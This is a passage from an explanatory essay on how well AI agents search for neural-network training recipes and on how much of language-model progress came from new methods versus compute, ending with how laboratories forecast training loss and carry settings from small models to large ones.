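| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

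Random search improved on the starting recipe by 0.0037. TPE, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, improved on it by 0.0142, nearly four times as much. This counts against the view that recipe search is brute force.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory failures, which the classical methods learned to avoid. But failed runs ended within 30 seconds, so random search had time for more runs. It made about 568 runs per attempt and completed about 250, while TPE made 317 and completed about 280. Random search still did much worse with nearly as many completed runs, so TPE must also have learned which of the workable recipes were good.

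The agent limited to 14 settings almost never ran out of memory, but it changed its recipe very little from one trial to the next. With each numerical setting scaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distance between its successive recipes was 0.057, compared with 1.38 for random search. Despite having information about neural networks, it did worse than random search because it kept making small adjustments to similar recipes. This version of the agent never used Opus 4.6, and the Qwen model had its step-by-step thinking turned off, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

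Permission to rewrite the code helped a great deal, provided the model was good enough. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights gained nothing and finished at 0.9910, whereas Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. The Opus result is best read as a tie with TPE. Ferreira and colleagues say it falls short, but the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between attempts, and each method had only three attempts.

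The tie was also between two different kinds of search. The agent could change anything in the program, while TPE searched within 14 ranges that people had set, so TPE's search started with some human knowledge built in.

### Combining knowledge with systematic search

Centaur uses CMA-ES to run the search, but in 30 per cent of the runs the language model can replace the recipe that CMA-ES proposes. The model receives that proposal, the centre and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, the five best recipes and the last 20 results. The Qwen model with 27 billion weights replaced the proposal every time. CMA-ES learns from the result whether or not the recipe was its own.

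One replacement shows what knowledge can add. The language model changed CMA-ES's proposed batches of 61 and 133,143 to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the way graphics processors divide up work. It also switched every layer to a form of attention limited to nearby text, which saves memory. That recipe set a new record for the run. CMA-ES could have reached the same values only by chance or after many trials.

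Overall, though, the language model set records less often than CMA-ES in the attempt that Ferreira and colleagues analysed in detail. The model chose 88 of the 275 recipes and produced 6 of the 24 records, a rate of 7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for CMA-ES.

The size of the language model mattered less than one would expect if its knowledge were the main benefit. With the 0.8-billion-weight model choosing only a tenth of the recipes, Centaur reached 0.9744 in two attempts, almost as good as with Opus 4.6. None of the nine methods replaced the model's choices with random ones, so part of the benefit may come from occasionally disturbing CMA-ES. When the 27-billion-weight model chose 80 per cent of the recipes, the score worsened to 0.9902, about the same as for the agent that worked alone on the 14 settings.

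The models in this experiment seem to have been poor at keeping track of a long series of results. CMA-ES and TPE do this by calculation. Both LLAMBO versions ran out of memory about as often as random search. One version did not show the model failed runs, which could explain its failures, but the other did and still failed 48 per cent of the time.

### Whether agents search architectures or only tune numbers

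Tuning the learning rate requires less understanding than choosing a different kind of network. To find out whether AI agents do the first or the second, Li examined 10,469 experiments that two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. The agents combined an existing pretrained network, which turns frames into numbers, with a smaller trainable network and a set of training choices. The choices from fixed lists alone allowed 108,000 combinations.

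Li attributed 94 per cent of the variation in scores to differences between architectures and 6 per cent to differences in settings within an architecture. In a sample with equal numbers from each architecture, the share due to architecture fell to 50 per cent. Most of the effect of architecture came from the choice of pretrained network. The winning network was V-JEPA 2, which had learned from video. Among experiments that used it, the choice of trainable network explained only 3.5 per cent of the variation.

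Li concludes that the agents really searched architectures. The percentages don't establish this, because they measure how much a choice matters, not how the agents made it. A random search over the same options would also find that the pretrained network matters most. Li's second dataset used only random recipes, and architecture still explained 75 per cent of the variation.

The direct comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents' best recipe had an average precision (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for the best of 50 random recipes. But Li started counting the agents' experiments only after the last of several bugs was fixed. By then, the agents had already run about 7,500 others and settled on V-JEPA 2. The random search started from nothing, so the comparison overstates the agents' advantage.

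The agents went beyond the options they began with. They proposed joining the outputs of three pretrained networks, and the best of some 50 variants ranked tenth overall. They were much worse at noticing when an experiment was not testing what they thought it was. The program ignored their choice of loss function for much of the campaign, and another bug caused it to score 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. An agent that reasons from such results may seem well informed but reach the wrong conclusions. People found these bugs, and fixing them produced the largest jumps in the best score.

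### What agents learn from earlier trials

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a speciality, such as architecture, data or the optimizer. All the agents could read a shared record of earlier proposals, code changes, scores and crashes. The agents worked on three tasks without human help and submitted 1,197 trials, of which 45 produced an improvement that the system kept.

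On Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, the agents lowered the error of a strong public recipe by 0.81 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they cut the time needed to reach 96 per cent accuracy by 4.59 per cent. On NanoChat, a small language model with a limit on training time, they raised a benchmark score from 0.1618 to 0.2244.

The NanoChat gain began when one agent noticed that most layers were using a slow method of computing attention and rewrote them to use a fast one. Later agents read in the record that this left time to spare, and they used it to train on more data. The target ratio of data to model size rose from 12 to 130 during the search. This was informed search, but it largely found a way to fit more training into the time limit, so part of the gain can be credited to compute.

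A control experiment on Parameter Golf tested how much the shared record mattered. Agents without the record had the same specialities and starting recipe as agents with it, and they still saw the best score so far. The table compares the first 200 trials of four arrangements. The starting recipe scored 1.0810, and lower is better.

| Arrangement | Improvements | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared record | 16 | 1.0731 |
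| Ten identical agents with a shared record | 10 | 1.0745 |
| One agent with a record | 14 | 1.0754 |
| Ten specialists without a record | 3 | 1.0774 |

Without the record of earlier trials, the agents found their last improvement by trial 75 and made 125 more attempts without finding another. They also exceeded the time limit for evaluation in 61.5 per cent of trials, compared with 19 per cent with the record, because they kept proposing changes that earlier trials had shown to be too slow. There was only one run of each arrangement, so the smaller differences may be luck, but the drop from 16 improvements to 3 is large. The language model had the same general knowledge in both cases, so most of the advantage came from feedback on earlier trials.

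Failures were also useful. One Parameter Golf proposal improved the score but made the file 2,056 bytes too large. The record included the exact excess, and nine trials later a new version saved enough space to fit within the limit.

Ning and colleagues classified 13.1 per cent of the trials as changes to the architecture, and they consider this a lower limit on the share that did more than tune numerical settings. They also say that the agents combined and adapted known techniques. None proposed anything as new in structure as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all large language models, but very few human researchers have done so either.

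### Changing how a model learns

A test from August 2026 used newer models and gave them more freedom. For *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ten research programs, each with a different kind of training algorithm, and asked agents to improve the algorithm. An agent had four hours on one chip and a quick approximate test. The benchmark then ran the agent's code from the start for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test the agent had not been able to use.

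On the benchmark's scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two-fifths of the attempts made the program worse or produced nothing usable. The low averages make the agents look weaker than they are, because a perfect result is often impossible. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. Chi and colleagues did not test human researchers on the same tasks.

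Of the agents' 263 submissions with a recognisable change, 141 altered only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved copy of the model to keep. The other 122 altered how the model learned, by changing the loss, the update rule, the training data or the kind of feedback. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141.

Stronger agents changed the algorithm more often, so this gap does not show that changing it causes better results. The gap also depends partly on one task, a puzzle game that the original program learned by reinforcement learning. Several agents worked out that they could compute the best moves and trained the model to imitate those instead, which solved the game completely. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

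When agents had more time to reason, they attempted deeper changes. At the lowest reasoning setting, 8 per cent of submissions changed how the model learned, and at the highest, 64 per cent did. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The agents also ran more evaluations. With OpenAI's models, the typical number within the four hours rose from 4 to 16, so the experiment can't separate the effects of more reasoning from those of more trial and error.

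Some of the best submissions resembled human research. On a task about combining 72 trained models, one agent first rebuilt the test to run in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then compared five methods. On a task about removing weights from a network, an agent got an implausibly bad result and traced it to a step that overwrote the first layer's input. After fixing this, it cut perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about each word) to about 13, from 53.4 with the original program. Chi and colleagues consider such diagnosis the exception among the submissions.

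### Newer models and new ideas

None of these comparisons used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and newer models are clearly better at this kind of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a fine-tuning program run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. Opus 4.6 tied with TPE, so a code-editing agent built on a current model might well beat TPE. The pilot doesn't settle this, because it measured how much people working with models sped up a program, and it included no classical search method.

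*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that current models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's optimization tasks, where a program can measure success. Models have more trouble choosing what to investigate. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

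In one of two Epoch AI studies that looked more closely at new ideas, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is strong evidence that spending on trials does not replace a good hypothesis, though it comes from a single technique. The standard is also demanding, because researchers usually try many ideas that fail before they publish one that works.

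In November, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. This fits neither brute force nor informed search well, because an agent that stops at its first attempt neither tries many candidates nor learns from earlier tries.

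## How much past progress came from new ideas and how much from compute

The agents in those experiments mostly improved training recipes by a few per cent. Human researchers have been improving recipes for more than a decade, while the compute used to train the largest models grew about a million-fold. To compare the two contributions, researchers measure recipe improvements in units of compute.

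### Measuring a compute-efficiency gain

Suppose an old recipe follows the scaling law L = E + kC^(−γ), where C is compute, γ = 0.05, and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. A run of 10^20 FLOP ends with a loss 1.00 above E. With the same compute, a new recipe ends 0.93 above E. The old recipe would need m times as much compute to match this, where m^(−0.05) = 0.93, so m = 0.93^(−20), or about 4.3. This is the new recipe's compute-efficiency gain.

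Because γ is so small, a modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. For the same reason, if a badly chosen learning rate makes the gap between the loss and E 2 per cent larger than it should be, the run does no better than a well-tuned run with a third less compute.

Combining such gains over many years usually requires two assumptions. The first is that separate gains multiply, so that a 2x and a 3x improvement together make a 6x improvement. The second is that each gain is the same at every scale, which is true only if the old and new recipes have the same γ.

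### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and loss on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They then fitted a scaling law in which the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D count for more as the years pass:

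L = A/(N e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. If a is 0.5, a model published two years later performs as if it had 2.7 times as many weights. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so better methods raise effective compute at a rate of a + b.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extended this trend over 2014 to 2023 and calculated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient. Later papers usually give that figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset. Compute grew about a million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be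 added, it supplied 58 per cent of the total gain and better methods 42 per cent.

They also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement came from larger models and more data. Better methods accounted for 41 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7 per cent from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3.

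Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and their data don't directly show a gain even half that large. Methods also improved as compute grew, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress in methods. If developers with good methods use less data because they can lead the field without more, the fit overestimates progress. In a simulation with a true rate of 45 per cent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and skill lowered the estimate to 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 raised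 it to 93 per cent.

If better-funded developers also have better methods, ideas deserve more credit than Ho and colleagues gave them. But the one piece of evidence Whitfill offers suggests that ideas deserve less. Controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. The rate is in the exponent, so if this correction applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low β to the scale of the models in their data.

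Anson Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" when he reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. He collected estimates of how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same capability, and they ranged from 1.1 to 300 times less. Some studies pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute used to reach it fell from one model to the next. With only a few models at each level, this method has produced rates as absurd as 30,000 times a year. A simpler comparison gives 2 to 5 times a year. It uses gpt-oss-20b, a recent small OpenAI model that far outscores GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after training with about the same amount of compute.

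Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. He finds even that rate hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer recipe would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not very different.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual improvement in methods at a factor of 2 to 6, and annual growth in the compute of the largest training runs at a factor of 5. The range for methods comes from a single study published in 2024. Ho and colleagues' confidence interval converts to a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year, so the report is probably repeating their estimate rather than independently supporting it.

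### Leading models and small models

Some ideas spread through the whole field and others stay inside one company. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to tell them apart using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modelled each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, as

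ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + company + remainder

A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 20 per cent to about 36 per cent. Dividing the other terms by 0.79 gives their equivalent in tenfold increases in compute.

| Source of improvement | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|
| Progress shared by all developers, first period to last | 7.5 |
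| Most efficient company compared with small developers | 61 |
| Efficient and inefficient models from the same company (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41 |
| Actual growth in compute between the best models of the first and last periods | nearly 5,000 |

Compute contributed more to the best models' scores than everything else combined. It accounted for 77 per cent of the score for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

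Progress seems to come mostly from compute in the leading models but mostly from new ideas in small ones. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15 per cent, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Shared progress and companies' own methods contributed about equally to the gains among major developers.

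However, the calculation counts only the compute used to train each model. Microsoft has the 61-fold advantage, and its small Phi models were trained partly on synthetic text written by larger models. Part of that apparent advantage may therefore come from the uncounted compute used to train and run the larger models.

The formula also assumes that an idea improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. If an innovation mainly helps large models, the fit will attribute much of its benefit to compute.

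### Rebuilding the old recipes

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the experimenter decides how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

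The gains were small. A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) gave a gain of 1.17 times, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44 times. Normalising the signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it gave 1.87 times. AdamW, the standard optimizer, beat plain gradient descent with momentum by a factor of 1.67. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

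The separate gains also did not multiply when the changes were combined. Gundlach and colleagues also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main kind of language model before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory, whereas a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was 7.9 times as efficient. By the same calculation, four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 would have made it 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33 times.

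They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Using this swap to measure the modern engine's value would overestimate that value. Old components in a modern network may perform badly for the same reason.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for changes they could not test: a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

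### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. The exponent γ was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the Transformer a compute-efficiency gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

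The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 above the minimum and 29 at 2.5. Extending the lines gives a gain of about 77 for the largest runs of 2017. A Transformer without the post-2017 changes had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so those changes bring roughly the same gain at every scale.

The second innovation whose gain grows with compute corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and data. A developer with a fixed budget C of about 6ND FLOP has to choose between a larger model (more parameters, N) and more data (more training tokens, D). In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that N and D should grow about equally. Later work traced the error to the Kaplan team's use of small models, their omission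 of some weights from the parameter count, and a fixed warm-up period for the learning rate.

For a run of 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 220 billion weights and 75 billion tokens. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues took from the Chinchilla study gives about 15 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens. They calculate that switching from Kaplan's rule to this formula improves training efficiency by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. This assumes that developers followed each rule while it was current, which is unclear for many models.

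For a typical large training run in 2023, which used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360, with the first two making up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large.

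The 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale is small for a decade of research, equivalent to about 9 per cent a year according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Even with the Transformer included, better methods would have given someone training with only 10^16 FLOP a gain of about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, would have brought over ten years.

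An earlier study, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), found a similar pattern. It reports that three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times on a model with 165 million weights, compared with 10 to 50 times for the Transformer in large runs. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that became valuable only when models grew. Researchers had tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem.

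### Why there is no single split

On a graph of loss (above its minimum) against compute, with both axes logarithmic, each recipe is a straight line that slopes down. The compute-efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between two lines. A better activation function moves the whole line to the left, so the gain is the same at every scale. The Transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's, so the two are close together for small runs and move apart as compute increases.

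The field started on the LSTM's line at the left and ended on the Transformer's line at the right. The new architecture's share of the improvement between those two points depends on the order of the changes. If researchers change the architecture first and add the compute later, the change is worth a factor of about 8, and the rest of the improvement is credited to compute. If they add the compute first, the same change is worth a factor of about 350.

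Compute also helps less without the Transformer. By the fitted exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute removes 37 per cent of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 47 per cent of a Transformer's. There is no single correct way to divide this extra improvement between the idea and the compute, just as there is none to divide a rectangle's area between its width and its height. Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to calculate a percentage, but this relies on the convention of averaging over the possible orders in which the contributions could be counted.

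Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a field that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then only makes its models larger. Because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, the method of Ho and colleagues would record steady algorithmic progress after 2018, although nobody had a new idea. The choice of baseline has the same effect in the calculations of Gundlach and colleagues. There, a series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture of experts becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but is better by a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers of the same size.

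*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual formula, capability equals algorithms times compute, is wrong, but suggests a different reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, so they looked for them. If compute had not grown, they might have found better ways to use small runs, as academic labs still do to some extent. We can't tell from the field's history how many of those methods were missed because nobody looked for them.

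### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate for 2023 extends their line by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The version they presented at ICML in 2026 gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The conclusion that two innovations supplied most of the logarithmic gain is more reliable than any of the totals, because it held under all of these changes to the exponents.

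The LSTM may also be poorly tuned. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Untried settings might make the LSTM's line steeper and reduce the gap.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They assigned mixture of experts a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

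The experiments also left out post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is about the combined gain from all the separate changes they tested.

### The case for better data

Nearly all of these experiments kept the training data fixed. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that they therefore miss the main cause of recent improvement. In his experience, few algorithmic changes have had a large effect, and most have helped far less than better data. Developers used to train on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

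In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested this idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each stage from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different pairings of recipe and text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. They scored each model by its average on ten fairly easy tests.

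With 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these would give a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han estimate that both changes at once gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. These gains therefore seem to overlap as well.

The result is compatible with a large role for the Transformer, because even the oldest recipe in the comparison used one. It also understates the value of model research if, as Patel and Han argue, the main benefit of newer designs was to make very large runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Runs of 10^19 FLOP are too small to have those problems.

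Data quality may matter less in large runs. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one can absorb a lot of it, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train on without repetition. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until using all the data was best. The results also depend on the test. Patel and Han tested how well models answer questions, which carefully chosen educational text should improve, while the 22,000-fold estimate is based on how well models predict ordinary text.

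Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training, divides progress differently. He credits the Transformer with a large gain, but thinks all later changes to the core learning method have added less than a 10-fold gain since 2018. He attributes the rest to longer context windows (the amount of text a model can use at once), engineering for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning whose effects he doesn't think a single efficiency figure can measure.

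Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy built to match GPT-2. Nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. These four numbers are guesses that fit the total, and other combinations would fit it too.

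Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys many more chips, and drops to 40 per cent because communication between the chips slows the work. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60. They could call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the company has only kept its old efficiency on a larger cluster. Anyone who multiplied the 1.5 by the growth in chips would count the gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.

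Progress from better data is hard to credit to either ideas or compute alone. People design the filters that select training data, but they can find good ones by training small models on different selections and comparing the results, which may be closer to trial and error than to insight. Synthetic data and distillation also depend on compute. The Epoch AI review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher model's abilities using 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

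### Improvements that shrink under careful testing

Research on optimizers shows that a published gain can easily come from weak tuning of the old method. Papers proposing replacements for AdamW have often claimed that the new optimizer trains a language model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

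They tuned every optimizer separately on the smaller models. They started from each optimizer's published settings, changed one at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. For the largest models, where this would have taken too much compute, they predicted the best settings from the smaller runs.

Many of the claimed gains disappeared. Several papers had used the same GPT-3 settings for AdamW, and changing only the learning rate made that baseline nearly twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best ones, such as Muon and SOAP, adjust whole matrices of weights together instead of treating each weight separately. At 1.2 billion weights, they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW and no longer improved scores on other tests. A fitted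 scaling law predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

Here the gain seemed to shrink as models grew, the reverse of the Transformer's history, but the shrinking may also have come from tuning. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived how the learning rate should change with a network's width and depth under each optimizer. They used a separate rule for weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

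Wen and colleagues also tuned very carefully, and neither study went beyond 1.4 billion weights, so it is still uncertain how much compute these optimizers save in the largest runs. The developers of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, trained it with a version of Muon. This shows that Muon works at that size, but not how much compute it saved.

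## How laboratories plan, test and pay for training runs

Careful comparisons like the optimizer studies take many runs, and a laboratory can usually afford only one run of its largest model. Laboratories therefore do most of their tuning on small models. They fit a scaling law to the results, use it to forecast the loss of a much larger model, and then pay for the large run.

### Forecasting the final loss

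Suppose three small runs use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute and end with losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. The loss fell by 0.40 with the first hundredfold increase and by 0.24 with the next, which is 60 per cent as much. If each further hundredfold increase also brings 60 per cent of the previous reduction, a run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest so far should end at about 2.13. If the loss at 10,000 units had been 2.37, the same calculation would give 2.16. Because a small error in one run can shift the prediction this much, laboratories fit a curve to more than three runs.

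OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of a large training run's final loss. The company fitted a scaling law to models trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on the company's own code, was very close to the forecast, but OpenAI published only a graph and not the size of the error.

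Some developers now publish their forecasts before the run ends. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, trained a series of models with one recipe, using from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the project's forecast for the largest model was within 0.2 per cent of the final loss, and the runs behind the forecast used 300 times less compute. If three-quarters of the loss is irreducible and γ is 0.05, a 0.2 per cent error in the loss corresponds to about 17 per cent more or less compute, which is still a small error for a 300-fold extrapolation. Percy Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the team had also forecast a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion weights, and that the actual loss was lower.

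Other forecasts have been much less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula to models with 14 and 30 million weights and used it to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on the models used for the fit. The formula also had to cover training on repeated text, which makes prediction harder.

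Knowing the training recipe can make a forecast much more accurate. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 forecast the rest of a small model's loss curve from the first 20 per cent of the run. Its average error was 0.58 when given only that part of the curve and 0.045 when also given the settings and code.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A forecast assumes that the large run will be as well tuned as the small ones, but the best settings change with size. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192. With the narrow network's best learning rate, the wide network trained very badly or not at all.

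They illustrate the cause with a sum of random numbers. Suppose a program adds n numbers, each about 1 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, and multiplies the total by a setting c. The total is typically about √n in size, which is 10 for 100 numbers and 100 for 10,000. If c = 0.05 works best with 100 numbers, it makes the result ten times too large with 10,000. Writing c as α/√n removes the problem, because the best α is 0.5 in both cases.

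Their method, μP, applies this idea to the starting weights and learning rate of every layer. Researchers can then tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights, copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, and beat the published results for that model. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining. GPT-3 was not a very demanding standard, since Wen and colleagues improved a small model a lot just by changing its learning rate.

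Copying settings from narrow networks to wide ones has a mathematical justification, but only experiments support copying them to networks with more layers, larger batches or longer training. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, don't transfer reliably.

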